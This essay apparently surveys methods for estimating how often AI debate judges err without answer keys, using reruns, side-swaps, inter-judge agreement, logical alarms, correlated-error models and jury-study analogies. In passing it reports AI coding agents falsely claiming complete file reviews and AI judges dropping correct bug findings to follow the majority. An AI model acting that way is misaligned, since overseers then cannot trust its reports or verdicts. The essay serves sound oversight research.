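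Two runs give different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%. The same calculation works for any split, so the flip rate equals the error rate over the whole set. The correct answers are distributed in the same way as the verdicts of a fresh run, so a second run can in effect replace the answer key for estimating the error rate.

However, a developer needs correct answers to tell whether the judge is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular and argue that anyone who has the correct answers needed to check calibration might as well use them to measure the error rate.

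To test how well calibration holds up, they also trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new images from the same set and on a second set that included images from a different source. Calibration got worse as the classifiers disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the second set. A developer would face both problems when checking a judge on hard questions that differ from any with known answers.

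Kirsch and Gal object more to the guarantee than to the original observation. In their experiments, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. A flip rate might therefore help a developer tell which of two sets of questions is harder, even if it doesn't give the error rate for either.

There is a further reason for doubt with debate, because reruns of one judge use the same weights and repeat the errors it learned in training. The image classifiers were trained separately, so they had some chance to learn different things. The judge would be calibrated only if every answer that won all of the reruns were right.

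Suppose a judge rules twice on each of 1,000 questions. It is always right on 600 of them and tosses a coin on the other 400. Of those 400, we should expect the verdict to flip on 200, be wrong both times on 100, and be right both times on 100. That makes 400 wrong verdicts out of 2,000, with 200 from the flips and 200 from the questions it got wrong twice. The error rate is therefore 20%, the same as the flip rate.

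Now suppose the judge's false belief about passports makes it get 150 of the 600 easy questions wrong in both runs. This adds 300 wrong verdicts and brings the error rate to 35%, but there are still 200 flips. The floors of 10% and 11.3% still hold, while the 20% upper limit and the 20% estimate are too low.

### How repeatable are AI judges?

Most recent measurements come from AI judges that compare two answers to a user's request, not two sides of a debate. They are still relevant because a debate judge also chooses between two pieces of text. But only some of the researchers checked whether the repeatable verdicts were correct.

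In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) used four small open-weight models to judge 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as objectively correct. When they reran 100 of the pairs in the same order, no judge changed any verdicts, but when they reversed the order of the answers in those pairs, each judge changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

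Verdicts that survived the reversal were right only 60% to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% that a judge necessarily averages on pairs where it flips. One of the four judges, Qwen3-4B, flipped on 31.5% of the pairs, which implies an error rate of at least about 16%. If the accuracy of its consistent verdicts fell within the range for the four judges, mistakes among them would add another 21 to 27 percentage points, more than the flips did.

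The calibration estimate clearly fails in the same experiment. With no verdicts changing between identical runs, the estimated error rate would be zero, but all four judges were wrong on more than 30% of the pairs.

Shaik and colleagues could also partly predict an order flip from the model's internal activations just before its first verdict. A developer with access to those activations might therefore be able to skip some of the second runs.

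Some judges change their verdicts on identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges from different model families ten times each on a hosted service, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. At that setting a model should always choose its most likely next word, yet some verdicts changed. But the same candidate model came out ahead in all ten reruns. The overall result can therefore be stable even when individual verdicts aren't, though a stable result could still reflect a mistaken preference.

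Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a larger repeat test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked AI coding agents to review sets of files, and 774 of the reports came from agents that hadn't opened every file. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of these reports eight times on identical input, deciding whether the report admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 of the 774 reports.

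A single verdict matched the most common verdict for its report 97.7% of the time. Since only one of the three categories can be right, at least 2.3% of the verdicts were wrong. If each verdict's share of the reruns equaled its probability of being right, the error rate would be under 5%. But the test compared the verdicts with one another, not with correct labels, so any number of the 705 unanimous reports could have received the same wrong verdict on every run.

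Smyth and colleagues use the test more narrowly, to show that their headline percentages don't depend on sampling luck, and it is good evidence for that. Their judge also had less room for error than in a typical debate, because it received a list of the files that the agent hadn't opened. Of the 69 reports with mixed verdicts, 43 were borderline between leaving out the gap and falsely claiming a complete review. Some of those verdicts may have changed more because the boundary between the categories is vague than because the judge misread the report.

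*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured both repeatability and accuracy for a wide range of judges. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score, 0.992 out of 1, but agreed with the correct label on only 64.5% of JudgeBench questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower repeatability score, 0.977, but agreed with 96.4% of the labels. These figures describe each judge overall, so they don't show how often a verdict that stayed the same across reruns was correct.

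Qwen 3 8B also favoured one position, choosing it about 69% of the time on MT-Bench, an easier benchmark based on human preferences. If it never called a tie, reversing the order must have changed its verdict on at least 38% of the pairs. Rerunning the judge in the same order would have revealed almost none of this bias.

Flips under reversal seem more closely related to accuracy. In the same study, the median judge flipped on 9% of MT-Bench questions and 17% of the harder JudgeBench questions. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of JudgeBench questions, which puts a floor of 19% on its error rate, and it disagreed with about 32% of the labels. Llama 3.3 70B had a floor of about 13% and disagreed with about 34%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were right more than 95% of the time, flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

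### Is order bias still a problem?

Recent studies disagree about how much position bias language-model judges still have. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), it has "almost disappeared" from the judges of 2026. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) reported that when judges had to pick one of two summaries, reversing the order flipped between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of their verdicts.

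The models probably account for part of the difference, since GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 both date from 2025. The task may matter too, because two summaries can be almost equally good, and a judge who isn't allowed to call a tie may then fall back on their order. These rates therefore don't necessarily imply floors of 12% to 26.5%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* makes the related point that forced choices can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality.

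The bias varies even among recent models. In spring 2026 measurements by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split between the two positions, while GPT-5.4 was about 8 points away. Developers should test their own judge on their own kind of question, which takes little effort and requires no labels.

### New debates and steady accuracy

There is less evidence from debates that researchers reran from the start. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had two AI agents debate whether a document was relevant to a search query. The agent arguing for relevance spoke first in one run, and the other agent spoke first in the rerun. The final label stayed the same in 654 of 676 cases. The 22 flips imply an error rate of at least 1.6%. That minimum is low, but the comparison covered only cases where the agents had reached a consensus, which were probably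 the easier ones.

Eight of the labels changed from relevant to irrelevant and 14 changed the other way. The researchers take this rough balance to mean that speaking order made no difference. To confirm this, they would need to know how many labels change when the same agent speaks first both times, a control that Shaik and colleagues included in their own study. Accuracy against known labels was about the same in both orders, but this compared totals rather than individual cases.

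Totals can hide a lot, as *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tests a form of debate in which five copies of GPT-5.2, each with a different checking role, discuss whether a proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem is correct. No copy has to defend an assigned side, and the panel accepts an answer if at least three of the five find that the evidence supports it. The researchers ran the system three times on 195 proposed answers, 58 of them correct.

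| Run | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.2% | 4 | 21 |
| 2 | 87.2% | 3 | 22 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 2 | 20 |

The system was wrong about 12% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed between runs. Cheng and colleagues compared each run with the correct answers but published only the totals, so we don't know whether the system made the same mistakes each time.

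The first two runs made 25 mistakes each, which is consistent with a flip rate anywhere from 1% to about 26%. If the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, only two verdicts changed between the runs, one on a wrong answer and one on a right answer, and nearly all of the errors were stable. If the mistakes didn't overlap at all, 50 verdicts changed, and half the flip rate, 13%, would account for the entire error rate in those runs.

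The difference matters because a majority vote over several runs can correct mistakes that vary from run to run but not mistakes that repeat. Steady accuracy doesn't show which kind a system makes. In the same study, a single GPT-5.2 judge scored 72.8%, 72.8% and 73.8% in its three runs, so it was just as steady but made about twice as many mistakes. *MADIAVE* (2025), which used debate to work out product attributes, reported an accuracy of 87.5% for GPT-4o with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between runs. About one answer in eight was wrong in each run, but the wrong answers may have differed between runs.

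## What can agreement between judges say about accuracy?

Rerunning a debate can't expose a false belief that the judge brings to every run, but a second judge might not share it. If one judge thinks passports take months and another has heard of expedited service, they will sometimes choose differently between Alaska and Bali.

Suppose two judges read the same 200 debates and disagree about 36 of them, or 18%. As with a flip, one verdict in each disagreement is wrong, so together they made at least 36 mistakes. If d is the share of questions on which they disagree, and e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, then:

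e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

The two error rates therefore average at least 9%, the same minimum that an 18% flip rate implies for a single judge.

The gap between the two error rates can't be larger than d either, because one judge can only do better than the other on questions where their verdicts differ. A developer who knows one judge's error rate can therefore put limits on the other's. If a panel of specialists is wrong 5% of the time and an AI judge disagrees with the panel on 18% of questions, the AI judge's error rate is between 13% and 23%. Someone first has to establish the panel's error rate on questions of the same kind.

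### No-knowledge alarms

A developer may only want to know whether the judges meet some minimum standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that goes off when no possible answer key would let every judge meet that standard.

Suppose two judges each read 100 debates about whether a research plan contains a serious error. The developer requires each judge to be right about more than half of the flawed plans and more than half of the sound ones. Judge 1 calls 80 plans flawed and 20 sound, while Judge 2 calls 20 flawed and 80 sound.

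Nobody knows how many plans are flawed, so the developer tries every number from 0 to 100 and works out which scores are possible for each judge. If 50 plans are flawed, Judge 2 fails, because it called only 20 plans flawed and so can't have caught more than 20 of the 50. If 30 are flawed, Judge 1 fails, because 70 plans are sound and it called only 20 plans sound. Judge 2 can pass only if fewer than 40 plans are flawed, and Judge 1 only if more than 60 are. No number satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge must fail, and the alarm goes off.

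With more judges or more kinds of verdict, the developer can do this search with standard linear programming software. The unknowns are the number of flawed plans and the number of correct verdicts of each kind. These are whole numbers connected by linear rules. For example, if F of the 100 plans are flawed, and a judge calls r plans flawed and is right about c of those, it must be right about 100 − F − (r − c) of the sound plans. The software finds the combinations that obey all the rules. On a test of ten questions, 286 combinations are possible for one judge, but only 35 remain once we know that it gave one answer four times and the other six times.

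Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, tried the method on three models that had graded 281 arithmetic solutions written by a fourth. Mistral Large called 27 of the solutions wrong, Claude Haiku 146 and GPT-4 Turbo 234. With a 50% requirement, the alarm goes off when the shares of solutions that two judges call wrong differ by about 50 percentage points or more. Only Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo were that far apart. The answer key showed that both had failed the requirement. Mistral Large had caught 26 of the 237 wrong solutions, and GPT-4 Turbo had recognised 21 of the 44 correct ones.

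Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) says in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that the alarms have no false positives. This follows logically if every question has a correct answer, but a mistake in the calculation could still cause a false alarm. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 preferred answer A 4 times, preferred answer B 18 times and called 3 ties, while the panel preferred A 5 times, preferred B 10 times and called 10 ties. According to the paper, these counts set off the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%.

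That figure looks wrong. Suppose the correct verdict is A for 6 pairs, B for 15 and a tie for 4. GPT-4 could then be right about 4 of the A pairs, 15 of the B pairs and 3 of the ties, and the panel about 5, 10 and 4. Both would be right about at least two thirds of the pairs of each kind, so the alarm should not go off at 46%.

The alarm doesn't identify which judge has failed. Corrada-Emmanuel also states its main limitation: "It can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect." If both judges call 50 plans flawed, they could both have judged every plan correctly or every plan incorrectly.

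Counting verdicts works only if they mean the same thing on every question, as "flawed" and "sound" do. If each debate has its own two answers and the developer shows them in random order, every judge will pick the first about half the time, whatever their accuracy. The developer then has to compare the judges question by question. If they disagree on more than 20% of the questions, they can't both be right at least 90% of the time, by the inequality at the start of this section.

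### Estimating error rates from three judges

To get an estimate instead of a floor, the developer has to assume something about how the judges' mistakes are related. The usual assumption is independence, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another judge more likely to get it wrong. Dawid and Skene used it in 1979 to estimate the accuracy of doctors who had reviewed the same medical charts. Their method alternates between guessing the correct answers from the doctors' verdicts and scoring the doctors against those guesses, until the results stop changing.

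With two possible answers, there is a simpler version, due to Emmanouil Platanios and colleagues. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate a is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂, which we can rewrite as:

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, so a third judge is necessary. Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to find all three error rates:

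(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and each judge has an error rate of 10%. The judges don't have to be equally good. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, their error rates are 5%, 10% and 20%.

There is a second solution, because 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. Three judges who are each wrong 90% of the time would agree as often as three who are each wrong 10% of the time, so the developer has to assume the judges are better than chance.

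*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proved that a method for questions with two answers converges on the true accuracies if the classifiers' errors are independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also used logical constraints, such as the rule that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real data sets. These methods can work well, but in a debate all the judges read the same arguments, so their errors may not be independent.

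Suppose a persuasive false argument fools all three judges on 15% of the questions. On the other 85%, each judge still makes independent mistakes 10% of the time. The judges always agree on the 15%, so each pair's agreement rate rises from 82% to 84.7%. The developer sees more agreement and concludes that the judges have improved.

| | Estimate, assuming independence | True figure |
|---|---|---|
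| Error rate of each judge | 8.3% | 23.5% |
| Error rate of a majority vote | 2.0% | 17.4% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | under 0.1% | 19.6% |

The lower bound from the start of the section still holds. The judges disagree on 15.3% of the questions, so their average error rate must be at least 7.65%. The estimate is barely above that bound and far below the true rate.

A fourth judge wouldn't help much if the same argument misleads it too. Each of the six pairs of judges would agree on 84.7% of the questions, just as they would if the four judges made independent errors at a rate of 8.3%. All four would agree on 70.8% of the questions, compared with 70.6% if their errors were independent. That difference is too small to notice in a test of ordinary size.

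Judges can also make the same mistakes without being tricked, because some kinds of question are harder than others. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues make this objection to the pairwise formula in their 2024 paper. Suppose half of the plans are flawed, and each judge independently misses 20% of the flawed ones but never objects to a sound one. Each judge's error rate is 10%, but the judges agree 84% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 8.8%.

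Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues prefer a method that estimates accuracy separately for each type of answer. It sometimes returns an impossible value, such as an imaginary number, from which the developer can tell that the errors weren't independent. In the example with the persuasive argument, the developer would get no such obvious warning, because an error rate of 8.3% looks ordinary.

### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

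AI judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Sharing a developer or a base model also made this more likely, but one of the most extreme pairs, a Google model and one from the company Writer, had no publicly known connection. They gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

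In a debate between two answers, judges who are both wrong necessarily choose the same one. What matters is therefore how often they are wrong on the same question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this into two parts. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' mistakes (0 for independent mistakes, and 1 if two equally accurate judges make exactly the same ones), then:

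share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Two judges who are each wrong on 20% of questions would both be wrong on 4% of them if their errors were independent, and on 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

Choosing judges from different developers is a natural remedy, but the benefit appears small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two judges each have a 20% error rate, the same reduction in correlation lowers the share they both get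 wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving their error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove without labels that two models share some mistakes. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. A side-swap can give the same kind of proof. If both judges pick debater X whichever answer X defends, both judges were wrong in the run where X defended the wrong answer.

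Like the other floors, this one misses consistent mistakes. When both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, no contradiction appears. Gorbett and colleagues had trained their probes on both claims in each pair, and in some cases contradictions revealed as little as 5% of the probes' shared mistakes. Making a judge more consistent can therefore lower the floor without making the judge more accurate.

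### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated mistakes affect a larger panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% together. Kohli expressed the loss as an effective number of votes:

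effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, almost none would have been wrong. Some of these mistakes may be debatable, though, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the human annotators disagreed. The result was similar on another task, in which the judges picked the better of two responses and the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

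Dawid and Skene's method couldn't make up for the judges' lack of independence. Together with another way of weighting the judges, it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel, even with access to the correct answers. If three judges were each wrong on 20% of two-answer questions and their mistakes had the correlation that Kohli measured, the pairwise formula would put their error rate at only 11%.

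*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It tested small models as judges of other models' solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The researchers formed all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. They attribute the lack of improvement to shared mistakes, but they inferred this from the panels' accuracy and didn't directly measure the correlation between the judges' mistakes.

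The task was also easier than judging a debate, since the judges could see the correct answer. Even so, the best judges scored only about 80% on the HellaSwag benchmark. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program that checked the solutions could make mistakes, so the judges may have been right in a few of the cases counted as shared errors.

### What happens when judges talk to each other?

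All the methods so far use verdicts that the judges reached separately. If judges discuss the case first, they may agree because they have influenced each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how much disagreement remained after such a discussion. Shu calls the procedure a debate, but the judges compared their views on whether a piece of code was correct, and nobody had to defend an assigned answer.

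Seven models from seven companies judged 600 programs written by other models. Shu ran each program against a full set of tests to find out whether it worked. The judges first gave their verdicts without seeing anyone else's. In each of the next three rounds, they saw the other six judges' previous verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again.

Shu dropped a program if any judge's reply didn't contain a readable verdict, which left 291 programs with complete results.

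| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% |

Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. A developer who reviewed every split verdict would have found two thirds of the panel's mistakes. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was still wrong about 22 programs, but all 22 verdicts were unanimous, so the same review would have found none of them.

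Discussion lowered the minimum error rate that can be inferred from the judges' disagreements without knowing the correct answers. Before the discussion, at least one of the seven judges dissented on 60.5% of the programs, so the judges' average error rate had to be at least 8.6%. By the end, judges disagreed on only two programs, and the minimum was no higher than 0.2%.

Persuasion explains little of this agreement. Of the judges who changed their verdict in the first round, 96.3% moved towards the majority of the other judges. One judge had found a real bug but withdrew the finding, explaining that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

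Shu also reran the first round under different conditions, comparing 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every condition. When the judges reconsidered without seeing any other verdicts, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, about 80% of the increase that the full discussion produced. Showing them the other judges' real verdicts without the reasoning produced 91.5% of the full discussion's increase, and adding the reasoning raised unanimity by a further 4.3 percentage points. When Shu showed them made-up, random verdicts instead, 89.5% of the judges who changed their minds moved towards the random majority.

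Even a private second look can therefore remove most of the disagreement. The developer should save each judge's first verdict before asking anyone to reconsider. An outside check is also more useful before judges reconsider. Shu replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before the discussion, this corrected the panel's verdict on two programs. After the discussion, it never changed the verdict, because a single vote can't overturn a large majority.

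The 291 programs were easier than the full set. The judges had originally split four to three on 31.1% of the programs that Shu had to drop in the first round, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Most of the unreadable replies came from one model, Doubao-Seed-1.6. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous mistakes rose from one to seven.

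### Who gives way?

In their 2026 study of unfamiliar scientific topics, Carro and colleagues used debates between assigned sides, then let several judges vote or deliberate. When human judges voted, the accuracy of their majority verdict rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any protocol with human judges.

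Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Among people in groups of two to four, individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after they discussed it. In another version, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy was 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the deliberation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

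For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. Each panel had three or seven judges, split so that one belief had a majority of one. This design keeps average accuracy near 50%, so the panels are more useful for studying how the judges influenced each other.

In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. The consensus requirement also lowered the panels' accuracy, from 49.0% before deliberation to 44.0% after. Most of the loss came from panels whose majority had started out correct, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

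Outnumbered judges changed their answer more often when they held the true belief than when they held the false one. In three-judge panels, 25.8% of outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with the false belief switched to the true one. In seven-judge panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges with the true belief in three-judge panels had reported slightly higher confidence, and after controlling for confidence, the difference in how often the two groups switched was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, and that judges may also have held more firmly to the false belief they had been told to adopt.

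When seven-judge panels combined different models, deliberation raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, only 11.1% of outnumbered judges who had the correct answer gave it up, while 27.8% of those who had the wrong answer corrected themselves. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic backgrounds to adopt, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using different models. They didn't test mixed panels that voted without deliberating, which would best preserve the judges' disagreements.

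## How close to a true error rate can the signals get together?

A developer can combine side-swaps and reruns in one audit. Suppose X and Y debate 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, exactly one of them right. They debate every question four times, with X arguing twice for the first answer and twice for the second. The same judge gives all 4,000 verdicts.

The judge picks the same answer all four times on 700 questions, splits three to one on 180, and splits two to two on 120. At least one verdict is wrong in every 3–1 split, and exactly two are wrong in every 2–2 split. That makes at least 180 + 240 = 420 wrong verdicts out of 4,000, an error rate of at least 10.5%.

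This floor is higher than either signal would give alone. Suppose the same debater won all four debates on 80 of the evenly split questions, and on the other 40 the verdict flipped between reruns under both assignments. If the developer compared only reruns, they would find a flip rate of 13% and a floor of 6.5%. If they compared only side-swaps, they would find two-sided wins in 19% of the comparisons and a floor of 9.5%. Adding these two floors together would be a mistake, because some wrong verdicts count towards both. The developer could also include verdicts from a second judge in the same count, and the floor would then apply to the two judges' average error rate.

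To get from the floor to an error rate, assume for now that the majority is right in every 3–1 split. Let s be the share of the 700 unanimous questions on which the judge is wrong all four times. Then:

error rate = 10.5% + 70% × s

| s | Unanimous questions the judge gets wrong | Error rate | Share of all wrong verdicts that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 7 | 11.2% | 6% |
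| 10% | 70 | 17.5% | 40% |
| 20% | 140 | 24.5% | 57% |

The assumption about 3–1 splits may also be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems and found that a majority vote often did worse than a single answer, because extra samples reinforce a wrong answer when it is the model's most likely one. But the error rate depends less on this assumption than on s. It would rise by 3.6 percentage points if the majority were wrong on 72 of the 180 questions, and by 9 points if the majority were wrong on all of them.

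### What further runs can and can't change

Some of the 700 questions would split if the developer ran more debates. A judge that errs 10% of the time on a question still has a 66% chance of getting it right four times in a row. More runs would move some of these questions out of the unanimous group and raise the floor a little.

Suppose the verdicts on 600 questions are still unanimous after a hundred runs. All 600 could be right, or 120 of them could be wrong. The judge never sees the answer key, so we would expect the same verdicts either way, however many more runs we do. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about voting over many samples, which removes random variation very quickly but is "blind to systematic bias".

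Auditing more questions doesn't narrow down s either. It only makes the 10.5% floor more precise. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample, the floor has a margin of error of about one percentage point. With 100,000 questions, the margin would be about a tenth of a point.

Economists call this situation partial identification. Data and assumptions together confine a quantity to a range, which *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* calls the identified set. The range would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. In the audit, the range depends on what the developer is willing to assume.

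| Assumption | Possible error rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly one answer to each question is right | 10.5% to 89.5% |
| Also, the majority is right in every 3–1 split | 10.5% to 80.5% |
| Also, at least half of the unanimous verdicts are right | 10.5% to 45.5% |
| Also, at least 95% of the unanimous verdicts are right | 10.5% to 14% |

Manski (2025) describes the trade-off as a law in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Only the last row gives a developer a usable figure, but that row's assumption needs support from outside the debates, such as labelled questions or expert review.

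Even expert labels leave some uncertainty if the experts make mistakes. In an example from *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), the labels are 90% accurate and a classifier matches 90% of them. The classifier's true accuracy could be as high as 100% or as low as 80%, depending on whether it repeats the labellers' mistakes.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, studied the closely related problem of using language models' yes-or-no answers to estimate the share of items with some property, such as the share of comments that are toxic. If the models' mistakes can be related in any way, the answers are compatible with every share from 0 to 100%. Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" answers as harmless comments do doesn't narrow this range, because both could still get the same number. Chen and colleagues also proved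 that any method whose 95% confidence intervals actually contain the true share 95% of the time must give the interval "0 to 100%" in at least 90% of cases.

The proposed remedy is to test the models separately and use the results to narrow the range. In an illustration with three models, recording which model gave which answer roughly halved the range compared with counting votes. A developer auditing debates should likewise record the side assignment, run and judge for every verdict, since a 2–2 split can come from a side-swap or from two flips.

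Gorbett and colleagues proved a similar result for pairs of models that check opposite claims. Without further assumptions, no label-free method can give a higher minimum for shared mistakes than their count of contradictions. They also worked out the best possible maximum, but it was too loose to be useful. For models' text answers, the typical maximum was between 71% and 94%, depending on the data set, while the models accepted the same false claim in 2% to 33% of cases.

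### Estimating the accuracy of juries

Courts faced this problem long before AI debate, because usually nobody finds out whether a jury was right. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006; published in a law journal in 2007), Spencer tried to estimate how often juries are right by comparing their verdicts with those of a second observer, the trial judge.

The data came from 290 criminal trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. Each trial judge reported what the verdict would have been without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials. In 17.6% the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, and in 5.5% the judge would have acquitted a defendant whom the jury convicted. They disagreed in 23% of the trials, and one of them was wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 11.5%.

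To get an actual estimate, Spencer assumed that juries and trial judges are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, then:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives an accuracy of 87%. The equation is the same as for independent reruns with a flip rate of 23%. An accuracy of 13% also solves it, and Spencer chose the higher figure. The method gives an accuracy of 89% for an older study of more than 3,500 trials from the 1950s, in which agreement was 80%.

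Spencer presents these figures as upper limits because the assumptions probably make juries look more accurate than they are. The estimate for juries drops to 82% either if trial judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries or if the two agree 6.5 percentage points more often than independent observers would.

Shared mistakes are likely because the jury and the trial judge hear the same witnesses, just as AI judges read the same debate. Suppose a convincing but false witness misleads both in 5% of trials, and their other mistakes are independent. With the same 77% agreement, the jury would be right only about 81.5% of the time, but Spencer's formula would still give 87%.

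Spencer also fitted a more detailed model, using ratings of how strong the evidence was in each trial, and estimated jury accuracy at 83% to 85%. This model still assumed that the two verdicts were independent, given the strength of the evidence and whether the defendant was actually guilty. Spencer acknowledged that strong but misleading evidence would break that assumption. The results also depended on the choice of model. In one simpler version, the estimated chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant was 6% instead of 25%, though Spencer rejected that version because it fitted the data noticeably worse.

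The meaning of "correct verdict" is somewhat ambiguous. If a guilty defendant goes free because the prosecution had little evidence, the jury has followed the law but reached the wrong conclusion about what happened. Similarly, if Bob never mentions expedited passports, a judge who picks Alaska may have reasoned well from the debate, but this still counts as an error in the audit because Bali was the right answer.

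Nobody could check the jury estimates, but in some other cases the truth was available afterwards. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses two such cases. In the first, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment. A model based only on agreement between the tests estimated that the first test gave a false alarm for 13% of people with normal hearing, when the true figure was 40%.

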